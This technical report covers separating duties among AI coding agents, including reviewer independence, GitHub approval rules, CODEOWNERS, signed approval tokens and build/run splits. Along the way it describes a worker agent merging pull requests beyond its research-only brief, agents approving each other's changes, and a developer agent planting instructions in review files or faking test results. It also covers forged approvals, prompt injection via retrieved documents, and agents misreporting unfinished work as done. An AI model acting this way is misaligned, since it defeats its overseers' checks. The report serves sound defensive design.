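The repository can instead start a review whenever someone opens a pull request or adds a commit. A workflow loads the reviewer's definition from the protected branch, fetches the head commit and posts the result with a credential that no other agent can reach. The orchestrator then doesn't choose the reviewer, write its brief or relay its verdict. The workflow file must come from the protected branch too.

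The orchestrator can still trigger more reviews by having the developer add commits. Wahi's system has a similar weakness, since its optimizer can revise a rejected draft while remembering the auditor's objections. Wahi limits the optimizer to three attempts, partly because a draft that passes on the third may be an improvement or may just suit the auditor better. A coding pipeline could likewise send a change to a person after several rejections.

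For most teams, the best arrangement is probably to let a model orchestrate development and have the repository start the review required for merging. The orchestrator can still ask for informal reviews during the work to catch mistakes early, but these shouldn't count towards the merge gate.

### When agents route approvals through each other

Jing takes the objection that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other" from *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post by Kovrr, which sells AI governance software. In the post's example, one agent drafts payment instructions, another validates their format and a third submits validated instructions. Each permission looks reasonable in an access review, but together the agents can make payments that nobody authorized. Kovrr presents no measurements, but the login example shows how the same thing could happen in a coding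 pipeline.

Kovrr recommends that no delegation path run from an identity that proposes actions to one that approves them. An orchestrator that directs the developer is a proposer, so it must not be able to start or instruct the reviewer whose approval counts. The orchestrator then can't use that reviewer's powers through delegation.

Blocking direct messages between the developer and the reviewer doesn't stop an orchestrator from relaying messages between them. In L3M, two agents with the same parent can't write to each other by default, but each can exchange messages with the parent, which may be the orchestrator.

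Another approach is to put a fixed policy gate between a decision and its execution, as Jing does. The gate applies the same rules no matter how agents pass a request around, but it can't check whether the reset code is safe. Jing's single-use approvals also don't show that the approving agent decided independently.

Even with no delegation path, the reviewer has to read what the developer wrote, and a comment in the code could persuade it to approve, so some influence will always remain. Human reviewers face this problem too, but agents can retry with little effort, and the author and reviewer may be copies of the same model. The objection rules out a pipeline where one agent briefs both the developer and the reviewer. Without that path, it is a reason to choose the reviewer carefully and to require a person's approval for sensitive changes. Manji adds that a record of a person's decision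 is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel no agent can use.

### Rules for delegation

A child agent should never receive more than its parent may pass on. What a parent may pass on can differ from what it can do itself, as with OpenClaw's intake agent, so a designer needs to record both:

```
can(child)  ⊆ pass(parent)
pass(child) ⊆ pass(parent)
```

Here `can` is the set of powers an agent may use and `pass` is the set it may give to others. The second line prevents a child from giving a grandchild something the child's own parent could not have given. L3M enforces a similar limit by refusing any request for a wider grant.

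These conditions alone don't separate duties, because an orchestrator that may pass on permission to write, approve and merge meets both and still controls the whole task. In the login pipeline, `pass(orchestrator)` should include writing but not approving, and the reviewer should get its approval credential from the repository's workflow.

The limit also has to apply to tools and credentials, because a narrow brief doesn't restrict what an agent is able to do. Manji reports that a worker agent at Bashi AI merged two pull requests and opened a new one to replace another, even though its brief allowed only research.

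Each privileged action needs its own authorization check when it happens. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this especially after handoffs, delays and retries, and warns against treating an upstream agent's output as proof of authorization. If the orchestrator tells the merger that the reviewer has approved, the merger should look up the approval on GitHub and confirm that it covers the head commit. Someone may have withdrawn the approval while the merge was waiting.

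Stopping an orchestrator should also stop the agents it started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the risk that subagents keep running unseen after their supervisor has ended. A developer agent left running could keep adding commits to a pull request that everyone believes is finished.

A reviewer should not be able to start or direct other agents, so in Claude Code its tool list should omit `Agent` and `SendMessage`. Anthropic makes `SendMessage` available even to background subagents, and a subagent that has it starts with a list of the other named agents in the session. By default, OpenClaw gives subagents a tool for starting their own subagents until they reach the fifth layer, so an OpenClaw reviewer should be explicitly denied that tool.

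Finally, the reviewer should receive the original task and diff directly. A script can save the user's request before the orchestrator interprets it, add the user's later corrections, and attach the complete diff between the head commit and `main`. The orchestrator may add an explanation, but not in place of the request. Eisenach and colleagues warn that a reason written by a model can omit where a value came from, and the reviewer can't see the omission.

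Most Claude Code subagents also load the project's `CLAUDE.md`, so a developer that can edit the reviewer's copy can give the reviewer instructions. Setting `omitClaudeMd: true` in the reviewer's definition stops it from loading the file, and the team can put the coding conventions the reviewer needs in the definition itself.

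## Choosing a reviewer that judges independently

A reviewer with its own credential, a tight sandbox and an accurate brief can still miss the same bug as the developer. Those limits separate the two agents' authority, but whether the reviewer judges independently depends on what it has read, which model it runs on and what evidence it checks the code against.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. In the survey, 47% said their organizations depend on coding agents to check their own work, and 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The 47% probably covers different arrangements, from an agent rereading its work in the same session to a separate agent on the same model.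 The survey also found that 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. This removes false alarms but can't catch bugs the tool missed.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a developer agent leaves 100 defects in its code and a reviewer normally catches 70% of defects. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the developer's, 30 defects get through. But if the reviewer can't recognize half of the defects, for the same reasons that led the developer to make them, all 50 of those get through. The reviewer also misses 15 of the other 50, so 65 get through in total.

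If s is the share of defects that the reviewer can't see and c is its catch rate on the rest, then:

```
share that gets through = s + (1 - s) × (1 - c)
```

The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Review | Defects that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One independent reviewer that catches 70% | 30 |
| One reviewer that is blind to half and catches 70% of the rest | 65 |
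| The same, but catching 90% of the rest | 55 |
| Two reviewers, both blind to the same half, each catching 70% of the rest | About 55 |
| The blind reviewer, then an independent one that catches 70% of what remains | About 20 |

These numbers are invented, and real blind spots are usually partial. But an independent reviewer that caught only half of all defects would still beat the blind reviewer at 90%. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot soon stops helping.

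### Where shared mistakes come from

Suppose the developer's new login code counts failures separately for `Ana@example.com` and `ana@example.com`, although both belong to one account. An attacker then gets extra guesses for every way of capitalizing the address. A reviewer could miss this for any of five reasons:

| What the two agents share | Why the reviewer misses the bug | What would help |
|---|---|---|
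| The session | It has already read the developer's argument that the counter is correct | A new session |
| The model | It has the same habit of ignoring letter case | A capable model from another family |
| The brief | The request doesn't mention capital letters | Looking for gaps in the request before coding starts |
| The developer's explanation | The pull request states that the counter covers every login attempt | Reviewing the code before reading the explanation |
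| The developer's tests | Every test uses lowercase addresses | Tests from another party |

### Reviewing in a new session

The easiest change is to start the review in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own work: ten Python programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Song tested four review arrangements three times on each piece, for a total of 360 reviews, and scored them using F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

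| Reviewer | What it could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session | Only the work | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| New subagent | The original request and the work | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

Only the new session's advantage over a second review in the old session is statistically significant. In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the new session beat all three alternatives. Song later excluded one run because its records might not have been genuine model output, and the advantage over a single same-session review was then no longer significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence against asking the same session for a second review, but weak evidence that a new session beats a single self-review. Even the new session found only 27.1% of the planted errors.

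A more direct test keeps the code the same and changes only where it appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed, using AUROC, the chance that a correct patch gets a higher rating than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

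The score was 0.99 when a user message in a new conversation presented the patch. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its own previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The models mostly raised their ratings of wrong patches, which a reviewer needs to catch. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause this, and giving models more room to reason didn't reliably fix it. Keeping the author's conversation from the reviewer is therefore much more useful than hiding the author's name.

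This rules out the forked reviewer described earlier, which starts with a copy of the developer's whole conversation. Anthropic's *Code Review* says that Claude Code's `/code-review` command runs in a subagent with its own context window. That window may still contain the developer's conversation, since the same page calls the subagent "forked" in terminal sessions. A team that relies on the command should check the transcript to see what the reviewer received.

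### Do models favor their own code?

A new session doesn't remove a model's preferences, and a model might prefer code that looks like its own. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested this by asking models to choose between two unlabelled solutions to a short programming problem. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's solution 63.4% and 64.2% of the time, so most of Claude's apparent bias toward its own code was a preference the other judges shared.

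Much of the remaining gap came from documentation. When only one solution had a docstring (a short description inside the code), Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. Once the code had a uniform style, no significant self-preference remained.

Older studies may have overstated self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may pick its own answer over a weak model's because its answer is better. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), self-preference is clearest when a model scores free-form text, and it was weak or absent when models revised their drafts against requirements that a program could check.

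In code review, self-preference is probably a smaller problem than missing the same bugs as the developer. It still makes sense to ask a reviewer for specific defects instead of a general quality score, because neat comments can raise a score without making the code correct.

### Using a different model

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on the HELM leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same company agreed on errors about two percentage points more often, after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, so better models may make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

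A small exploratory study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes confidently gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions. It warns against treating agreement between model families as evidence that an answer is correct.

The pattern is similar in code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and combined several solutions to each by majority vote. It compared the resulting gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three and five programs achieved only 43% and 44% of the expected gain, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. Mixing models therefore helps, but their failures are still far from independent. The study tested writing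 code rather than reviewing it, but a reviewer may well overlook a case that it would have got wrong itself.

#### What cross-model review adds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) extended the earlier experiment with reviewers from other companies, for a total of 900 sessions. One review by Claude in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews.

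Two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, 76 compared with 82 of the 145 that allow this comparison, and the difference could be chance. Much of the gain from mixing models may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, also came from another company but scored an F1 of only 24.0%, below Claude's 28.6% in a new session.

The 56.7% is also the highest result for a mixed pair. Across the three runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7%, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. On the ten Python programs alone, Claude in a new session scored higher than GPT-5.4 (40.7% against 37.2%), although Song didn't test whether that difference was significant. A second model could therefore help less with code than with documents.

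Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that it matters which model writes the draft and which reviews it. They gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and returned a final program.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
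|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude fixed 26 of Codex's failed programs and broke 5 that worked, while Codex fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13. Claude was the stronger writer, and its reviews brought Codex's results up to roughly Claude's level. This again suggests that a reviewer's ability matters more than whether it is a different model from the writer, especially since Codex also improved its own drafts considerably.

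The reviewers in this experiment could replace the whole program, and they broke working code by doing so. A read-only reviewer can't change the code itself, but a developer agent can still break it by following the reviewer's bad advice. Newer models have replaced both models tested here, so their ranking matters less than the finding that a weaker reviewer can make good work worse.

#### How current models perform

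Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 successive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. They used hidden tests from the original developers to check whether each request succeeded.

The review experiment paired wrong implementations that agents had submitted as finished with correct ones by the same model. Every model reviewed 2,180 programs from all ten author models. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss. The lenient reviewers, including all the Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. Reviewers told the two versions apart in only 4% to 19% of the pairs.

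This seems to contradict the AUROC of 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in new conversations. Their models wrote each patch in a single step, which probably explains the difference, because many of the failures may have been easy to spot. The agents in the newer experiment could run code and submitted only work they judged finished, so the remaining mistakes were ones they had already missed. A reviewer in a pipeline mostly faces mistakes that the developer has missed in this way, and changing the reviewer's model is unlikely to be enough to find them.

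### The brief and the developer's explanation

Two agents running different models can still misread a request in the same way. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write a missile-launch program from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, using 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language.

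Researchers kept the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Variety still helped, because majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

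A team can reduce this risk by having someone look for gaps in the request before any agent writes code. The reviewer can also list the questions the request leaves open and how the code answers them. In the login example, asking which addresses count as the same account would reveal the bug without the reviewer spotting it in the code.

There is only weak evidence that hiding the user's request makes a reviewer more independent. In Song's experiments, GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% with the request and 32.1% without it. Claude did worse with the request, but the difference was not significant. The reviewer needs the request, as in the orchestrator example, but not the developer's reasoning about the solution.

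In practice, that reasoning often reaches the reviewer. Abdo and Brom examined 81 recorded prompts to a reviewer that was supposed to receive only a document's location and its stage in the workflow. The orchestrator had added its own text to 39 of them, including summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them. It also sent one repeat review to a reviewer that still had its earlier context. They suggest having ordinary software build the prompt, but haven't tested this.

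The developer's explanation can still be useful later. A reviewer might first report its findings from the request and the code, then read the explanation and say which findings it answers. The original findings should stay in the record, even if the explanation persuades the reviewer to dismiss some of them.

### Evidence from outside the change

Tests are good evidence only if they can fail for reasons the developer didn't think of. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents declared their work finished once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a hidden mistake. If the developer forgot to handle capital letters in the input, it probably forgot to test for them too. A reviewer that reruns those tests learns whether the developer reported the results honestly, but little about whether the code is right.

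A reviewer with permission to run code might still not run the code under review. In an exploratory experiment, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had a coding agent judge 300 short programs. The agent accepted none of the 157 faulty programs, but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. It ran the original program once. A review report should therefore include the exact command, its output and the commit it ran on, and an automated check should confirm that this commit was the head commit.

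Better evidence comes from something that the developer didn't produce. For the login change, there are several possibilities:

- **Tests written from the request.** A party that hasn't seen the code writes them, and the developer can't edit them.
- **The previous version.** Running the old and new code on the same inputs shows whether password resets still behave as before.
- **Real data.** Addresses from past login attempts would probably include capital letters, which an agent might not think to invent.

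The first option needs care because a test writer that uses the developer's model may overlook the same case. Too few tests can also miss rare failures. All 48 programs that Ron and colleagues kept had passed 200 acceptance tests, but they later failed an average of 387 times in a million. Finding such failures requires large numbers of generated inputs or tests aimed at the difficult parts of the request.

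Outside evidence also helps the developer repair its work. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one attempt at a repair, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. In experiments with two models, one round of feedback naming the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds saying only that verification had failed. A reviewer should therefore report the input that fails and the expected result. Cuadron and Gupta add that this feedback must reach the agent doing the work, not just the agent that delegated it.

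False alarms reduce the benefit. In the same experiments, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. The strict reviewers rejected correct code about half the time, so a team should check these reviewers' objections before sending them to the developer.

Anthropic says its hosted review service uses several agents that each look for a different class of problem, then checks their findings against the code's actual behavior. The check filters out false alarms, but it can't find a bug that every agent missed. By default, the findings don't approve or block a change.

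Teams can also add a `REVIEW.md` file to the repository with instructions for the review, such as requiring a file and line number for every claim about how the code behaves. Every agent in the review treats this file as its highest-priority instructions, so the developer agent shouldn't be able to change it without someone else's approval.

For most teams, independent tests are the best place to start, followed by a new session for the reviewer. A second model is worth adding if it is at least as capable as the first and finds real defects in the team's own code.

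### Choosing a model and tools for the role

Calling an agent a critic doesn't make it good at criticism. Barrak tested the planner, executor and critic pipeline described earlier on 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and general reasoning. The test measured repairs, where a stage corrects the previous stage's wrong answer, and harms, where it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

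| Model | Planner's error rate, by test | Executor: repair and harm | Critic: repair and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% to 15.2% | 1.27% and 0.25% | 2.66% and 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.9% to 22.0% | 10.01% and 0.25% | 3.04% and 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% to 40.5% | 2.28% and 1.33% | 5.20% and 0.89% |

Claude repaired the most answers as an executor but did the most harm as a critic. GPT-4o was the weakest planner but repaired the most answers as a critic. Based on these results, Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic.

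The results don't strongly support that choice. The recommended team matched Gemini working alone on two of the three tests and did slightly worse on the third, while Gemini in all three roles matched or beat the mixed team on every test. The repair rates also depend on which model handled the previous step. As an executor, Claude sometimes worked from GPT-4o's error-prone plans and so had more to repair, whereas Gemini never did. These are older models answering multiple-choice questions, and Barrak gives two different version numbers for Claude, so the figures are a poor guide to choosing a model today. They do show that a model's performance in one role doesn't reliably predict its performance in another.

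Tools and instructions also need to suit the role. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that when the company replaced its reviewer's search tools with newer ones from its general coding assistant, reviews in internal tests cost more and produced fewer useful comments.

The tools worked, but their instructions suited an assistant that explores a whole project before changing it, so the reviewer searched widely, guessed at file locations and filled its context with irrelevant code. GitHub rewrote the instructions so that the reviewer would start from the diff, form a specific question, search for the relevant code and read only those lines. For example, if a change affected a permission-checking function, the reviewer would look for code that relied on the old behavior.

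Reviews with the new instructions cost about 20% less than with the old setup, at about the same quality. GitHub tried similar instructions in its general assistant and didn't get the same benefit. If a team creates a reviewer by copying the developer's definition and changing its name, the reviewer may explore the code like a developer and miss problems in the change.

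## Deciding whose approval counts and what it covers

Even a good reviewer's approval is evidence only if it shows who gave it and which code they read. GitHub records both for every review, but the repository's rules determine whether they affect a merge. If `main` requires only one approval, from anyone with write access, a second developer agent could approve the login change before the reviewer has opened it.

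### Why separate identities aren't enough

Each agent role needs its own identity on GitHub, usually an app that the team registers for that role. An approval then appears under the name of the role that gave it, and the team can revoke one role's access without affecting the others.

Giving a developer agent its own identity doesn't stop it from reviewing, though, because the permission to open pull requests also covers reviews. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, a comment, an objection and an approval are three values of the same request field, so a team can't issue a token that allows comments but not approvals.

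Suppose two developer agents work on different tasks, each with its own app. Neither can approve its own pull request on GitHub, but they can approve each other's. They might do so because the orchestrator told them to clear a backlog. The records would be accurate and the approvals would count, although the team never meant either agent to review anything.

The team can avoid this by having a separate program open all pull requests, so that the developers don't need the permission. If the developers keep it, the rule that counts approvals has to exclude theirs.

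GitHub counts approvals from reviewers "with write permissions", so it might not count one from a reviewer app that can submit reviews but only read the code. The team can test this in a separate repository first. If the reviewer needs write access to the code, it can also push commits, and the team then has to stop it from approving its own.

### Rules that decide which approvals count

#### Code owners

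A `CODEOWNERS` file lists the users or teams responsible for each part of a repository. If the branch requires review from code owners, a change to an owned file needs approval from one of its owners.

In a GitHub forum thread started by 0gajun, *Is it possible to add GitHub Apps Bot to CODEOWNERS?*, a staff member replied that the file can't include apps. The reply is old, but users were still asking for the feature years later, and GitHub's *About code owners* mentions only users and teams. The file is therefore a simple way to require a person's approval, as long as no agent uses an ordinary user account that belongs to an owner. A file for the login example might look like this:

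```
*              @acme/engineers
/src/login/    @acme/security
/tests/        @acme/test-owners
/.github/      @acme/platform
```

The last matching line applies, so moving the first line to the bottom would make the engineers the owners of everything. GitHub reads the file from the branch that the pull request would change, which means a developer can't choose the owners for its own pull request. It could still change the owners for later pull requests, so the file needs an owner too.

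GitHub looks for the CODEOWNERS file in `.github/`, then in the repository's top folder, then in `docs/`, and uses the first one it finds. If the existing file is in the top folder and nobody owns `.github/`, a developer could add a new file there, and GitHub would use it instead of the old one after the merge.

Mistakes in the file tend to weaken it. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if a named team doesn't exist or lacks write access. Anyone with write access can approve changes to files with no owner, so a misspelled team name could leave the login code without its security review.

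If a line in a `CODEOWNERS` file names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a stricter rule that requires a set number of approvals from a particular team for particular files. In one of its examples, changes to authentication code need two reviews from the security team. An organization can apply the rule to all its repositories, so a single repository's `CODEOWNERS` file can't weaken it.

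#### The last push

The ban on self-approval covers only the account that opened the pull request. A separate option requires the latest changes to have approval from an account other than the one that pushed them. If the reviewer pushes a commit to the developer's pull request and then approves it, that approval doesn't meet the requirement.

But this rule fails if someone else pushes after the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer edits `login.py` and the developer then corrects a spelling mistake. The developer pushed last, so the reviewer can approve the whole pull request, including its own edit. The safest remedy is to prevent the reviewer from pushing. If that isn't possible, the merge program should ignore approvals from every account that pushed a commit to the pull request.

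#### The person who assigned the task

If Maria asks GitHub's Copilot agent to write a change, she can approve the pull request, but her approval doesn't count toward the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says another reviewer must approve it. Maria and Copilot have different accounts, but GitHub in effect treats them as one party because she chose the task, which is stricter than counting principals.

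GitHub states this rule only for Copilot. If a team runs an agent through its own app, GitHub can't reliably identify who assigned the task. The team could save the requester's name with the task and add a required check that fails if that person is the only approver. Requiring approvals from two people is simpler but takes more reviewing time.

#### Ways around the count

Three other settings can undermine these rules:

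- **Administrators.** By default, branch protection doesn't restrict accounts with admin permissions. The team should turn on the setting that applies the rules to everyone and avoid giving any agent admin access.
- **Dismissed objections.** If a reviewer who requested changes isn't available, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection. That includes most developer agents, so the team should name the people who may dismiss reviews.
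- **False test results.** GitHub lets any person or integration with write access set the state of any status check, so a developer agent could report that the tests passed. For each required check, the team should choose the app whose results count.

### Tying an approval to one revision

GitHub stores a commit identifier with each review. If the reviewer doesn't supply one, GitHub uses the most recent commit in the pull request. This can give the wrong answer when a developer agent pushes during a review:

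1. The reviewer fetches commit A and starts reading.
2. The developer pushes commit B.
3. The reviewer approves without naming a commit.
4. GitHub records an approval of commit B, which the reviewer hasn't read.

The setting that dismisses old approvals doesn't help, because commit B arrived before the approval and GitHub compares later changes with the pull request as it stood when it was approved. The reviewer's script should always send the identifier of the commit it fetched, and a required check should compare that identifier with the head commit.

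An approval must still be dismissed if the code changes afterward. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before the merge. GitHub dismisses an approval if the diff changes, whether through a new commit, an update from the target branch or the merge of a related pull request.

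GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) extended this to changes that enter when the common ancestor of the two branches moves. In the same update, GitHub stopped combining approvals from different pull requests, because that practice had made it possible to merge into a protected branch without an approved pull request.

The last-push rule is a weaker substitute because it leaves old approvals in place. Suppose the branch requires two approvals. A security reviewer approves the first version, the developer rewrites half of it, and another reviewer approves the result. The pull request now has two approvals, but the security reviewer hasn't seen the rewritten half. GitHub recommends dismissing old approvals if a team worries about someone adding unapproved content to an approved pull request.

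An approval can also become misleading even when the diff stays the same. While the login change waits, another pull request might change how the site identifies accounts, in a file the login change doesn't touch. The approval stands, but the combined code may count failures against the wrong account.

Tests are the main protection against this. A team can require each branch to be up to date before it merges, or use a merge queue, which tests each change together with the latest target branch and any changes ahead of it in the queue.

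If every new push dismisses earlier approvals, pull requests need more reviews. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. Reviews have to restart automatically to keep up with that pace. According to GitHub, Copilot reviews a pull request only once unless the team selects "Review new pushes". Without that setting, a pull request could lose its approval and wait until someone asks for another review.

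#### Covering every branch that matters

Many teams release from branches such as `release-2.1` rather than from `main`. If only `main` is protected, a developer agent can push unreviewed code to the release branch.

A branch protection rule can cover several branches with a pattern such as `*release*`, and it can restrict who may create branches with matching names. Without that restriction, an agent might create a release branch containing its own code. Only one branch protection rule applies to each branch, so overlapping patterns can have unexpected results. GitHub's newer rulesets avoid this because several can apply to the same branch.

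Code owners also need checking on each branch, because each branch has its own `CODEOWNERS` file. A release branch created last year may still list last year's owners or have no such file.

### Tying an approval to the program that runs

A pull request approval covers source code, but users run the program built from it. If one agent can both build and release the program, it could ship one that doesn't match the approved code.

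L3M, the runtime that Eisenach and colleagues describe, can split this work between a builder and a runner:

| Stage | Agent | What it receives | Network | What it can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Builder | Public lists of the required packages | Yes | A cache of packages |
| Build | Builder | The source code, read-only | No | The finished program |
| Run | Runner | The finished program, read-only | No | A new output folder |

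The parent of the builder and runner agents identifies the program to the runner by its digest, a hash of its exact bytes. If anyone alters the program, the digest no longer matches. An attacker who plants instructions in the source code might get the builder to produce a harmful program, but the builder can't run it. An attacker who reaches the runner can't change the program it receives.

Building can still cause harm, because build scripts and compiler plugins run their own code. Eisenach and colleagues therefore require a sandbox around the build stage too.

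L3M also lets a person approve a Makefile, a file of build commands. The approval is a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts its commands call, so editing any of these files withdraws the approval. An agent that runs an approved Makefile can't supply arguments. Without these restrictions, the developer could change what an approved `deploy.sh` does by editing another script it calls, or an agent could choose which server it deploys to.

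The split between builder and runner is optional in L3M, and the parent that passes on the digest may direct both agents. If it does, it holds both duties by the test used throughout this report. A digest also identifies the program someone approved, but not the source code that produced it.

A coding pipeline can close both gaps by using a build server that no agent directs to handle the hand-off. The server builds the program from the approved commit and records the commit with the program's digest. The deployment system then rejects any program whose digest isn't in that record.

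### What a signed approval proves

Some designs have the reviewer sign a token that the next agent checks before acting. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. The supervisor was ordinary code, and the researcher and validator used the same model, Gemma 4 31B. The executor worked in a sandbox on a database of 1,000 email records.

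The experiment used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe. Before acting, the executor checked a signed token and compared the requested action with a separate policy. The token was valid for one task and, like the approvals in Jing's system, worked only once.

In the main attack, a compromised routine replaced the validator, forged an approval and signed it with the real key. Without either protection, all the unsafe actions went ahead in each of three runs. With both, none did. Safin and colleagues then tested the protections separately in a single run:

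| Protection | Unsafe tasks that went ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token made no difference because the attacker had the signing key. Signed tokens can still prevent forgery by an attacker without the key, but the experiment didn't test that.

In the main tests, the policy used the same labels that marked tasks as safe or unsafe, so its perfect score of 0% shows that the executor followed the policy, not that the policy could identify unsafe tasks. A separate list of permitted actions, written without access to the labels, also stopped every unsafe action, but the same researchers wrote both the list and the tasks.

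A second attack hid a fake approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. The validator didn't approve any unsafe tasks, but it became overcautious and blocked 49.1% of the safe ones. Adding another model call to remove fake approval claims before the validator read them cut this to 7.4%. The validator then wrongly approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, though the policy still stopped them. The fake claims were blatant, so subtler ones might be harder to remove.

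In a coding pipeline, the reviewer's GitHub token works much like the signing key. If the developer agent can read that token, the agent can submit an approval that GitHub can't distinguish from a real one. The merge gate therefore needs conditions that don't depend on the reviewer's token, such as tests reported by a separate app and a code owner's approval for sensitive files.

### Whether an agent's approval should count

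Companies that sell or build AI reviewers disagree about how much authority to give them:

| Reviewer | Can its approval meet a review requirement? | Can its objection block a merge? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot code review | Yes, if administrators allow it | Not by default, since it leaves comments |
| Anthropic's Code Review | No | Only if the team builds its own check |
| OpenAI's internal security review | Not reported | Yes |

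#### GitHub

In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approvals could count toward the required number of approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default. An enterprise can forbid it everywhere or leave the choice to its organizations, and repository administrators can limit the files that Copilot may approve. New commits cancel Copilot's approval. Every Copilot review also includes an assessment of whether the pull request looks ready, but that assessment alone doesn't count toward the required number.

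Copilot reads its review instructions, including files such as `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`, from the branch under review. GitHub says this lets people test new instructions before merging them. It also lets a developer agent add an instruction that makes Copilot more likely to approve the agent's own change. A team that turns on Copilot approvals should exclude all instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve, and require a person to approve changes to them.

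A few days before introducing the approval feature, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The approval announcement mentions no exception for these pull requests. If Copilot can approve them, one company's agents could write and approve a change that Maria, who requested it, can't approve herself. Teams should test this combination before allowing it.

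#### Anthropic

Anthropic's reviewer posts findings but leaves the decision to the team's existing process. Its status check always ends as neutral, even if the review fails or times out. GitHub accepts a neutral result for a required check, so requiring this one ensures only that the review has ended.

Anthropic suggests that teams who want to block merges use a program to read the number of serious findings from the check's output. The program should look up the result for the head commit and treat a missing number as a failure. Otherwise, a crashed review would look the same as one that found no problems.

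The UK Ministry of Justice's *Copilot code review* guidance similarly tells staff that comments from GitHub's Copilot are advisory and don't replace the existing approval process.

#### OpenAI

Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) summarizes a report by The New Stack that an AI security reviewer checks every OpenAI engineer's pull request and can block a merge without human involvement.

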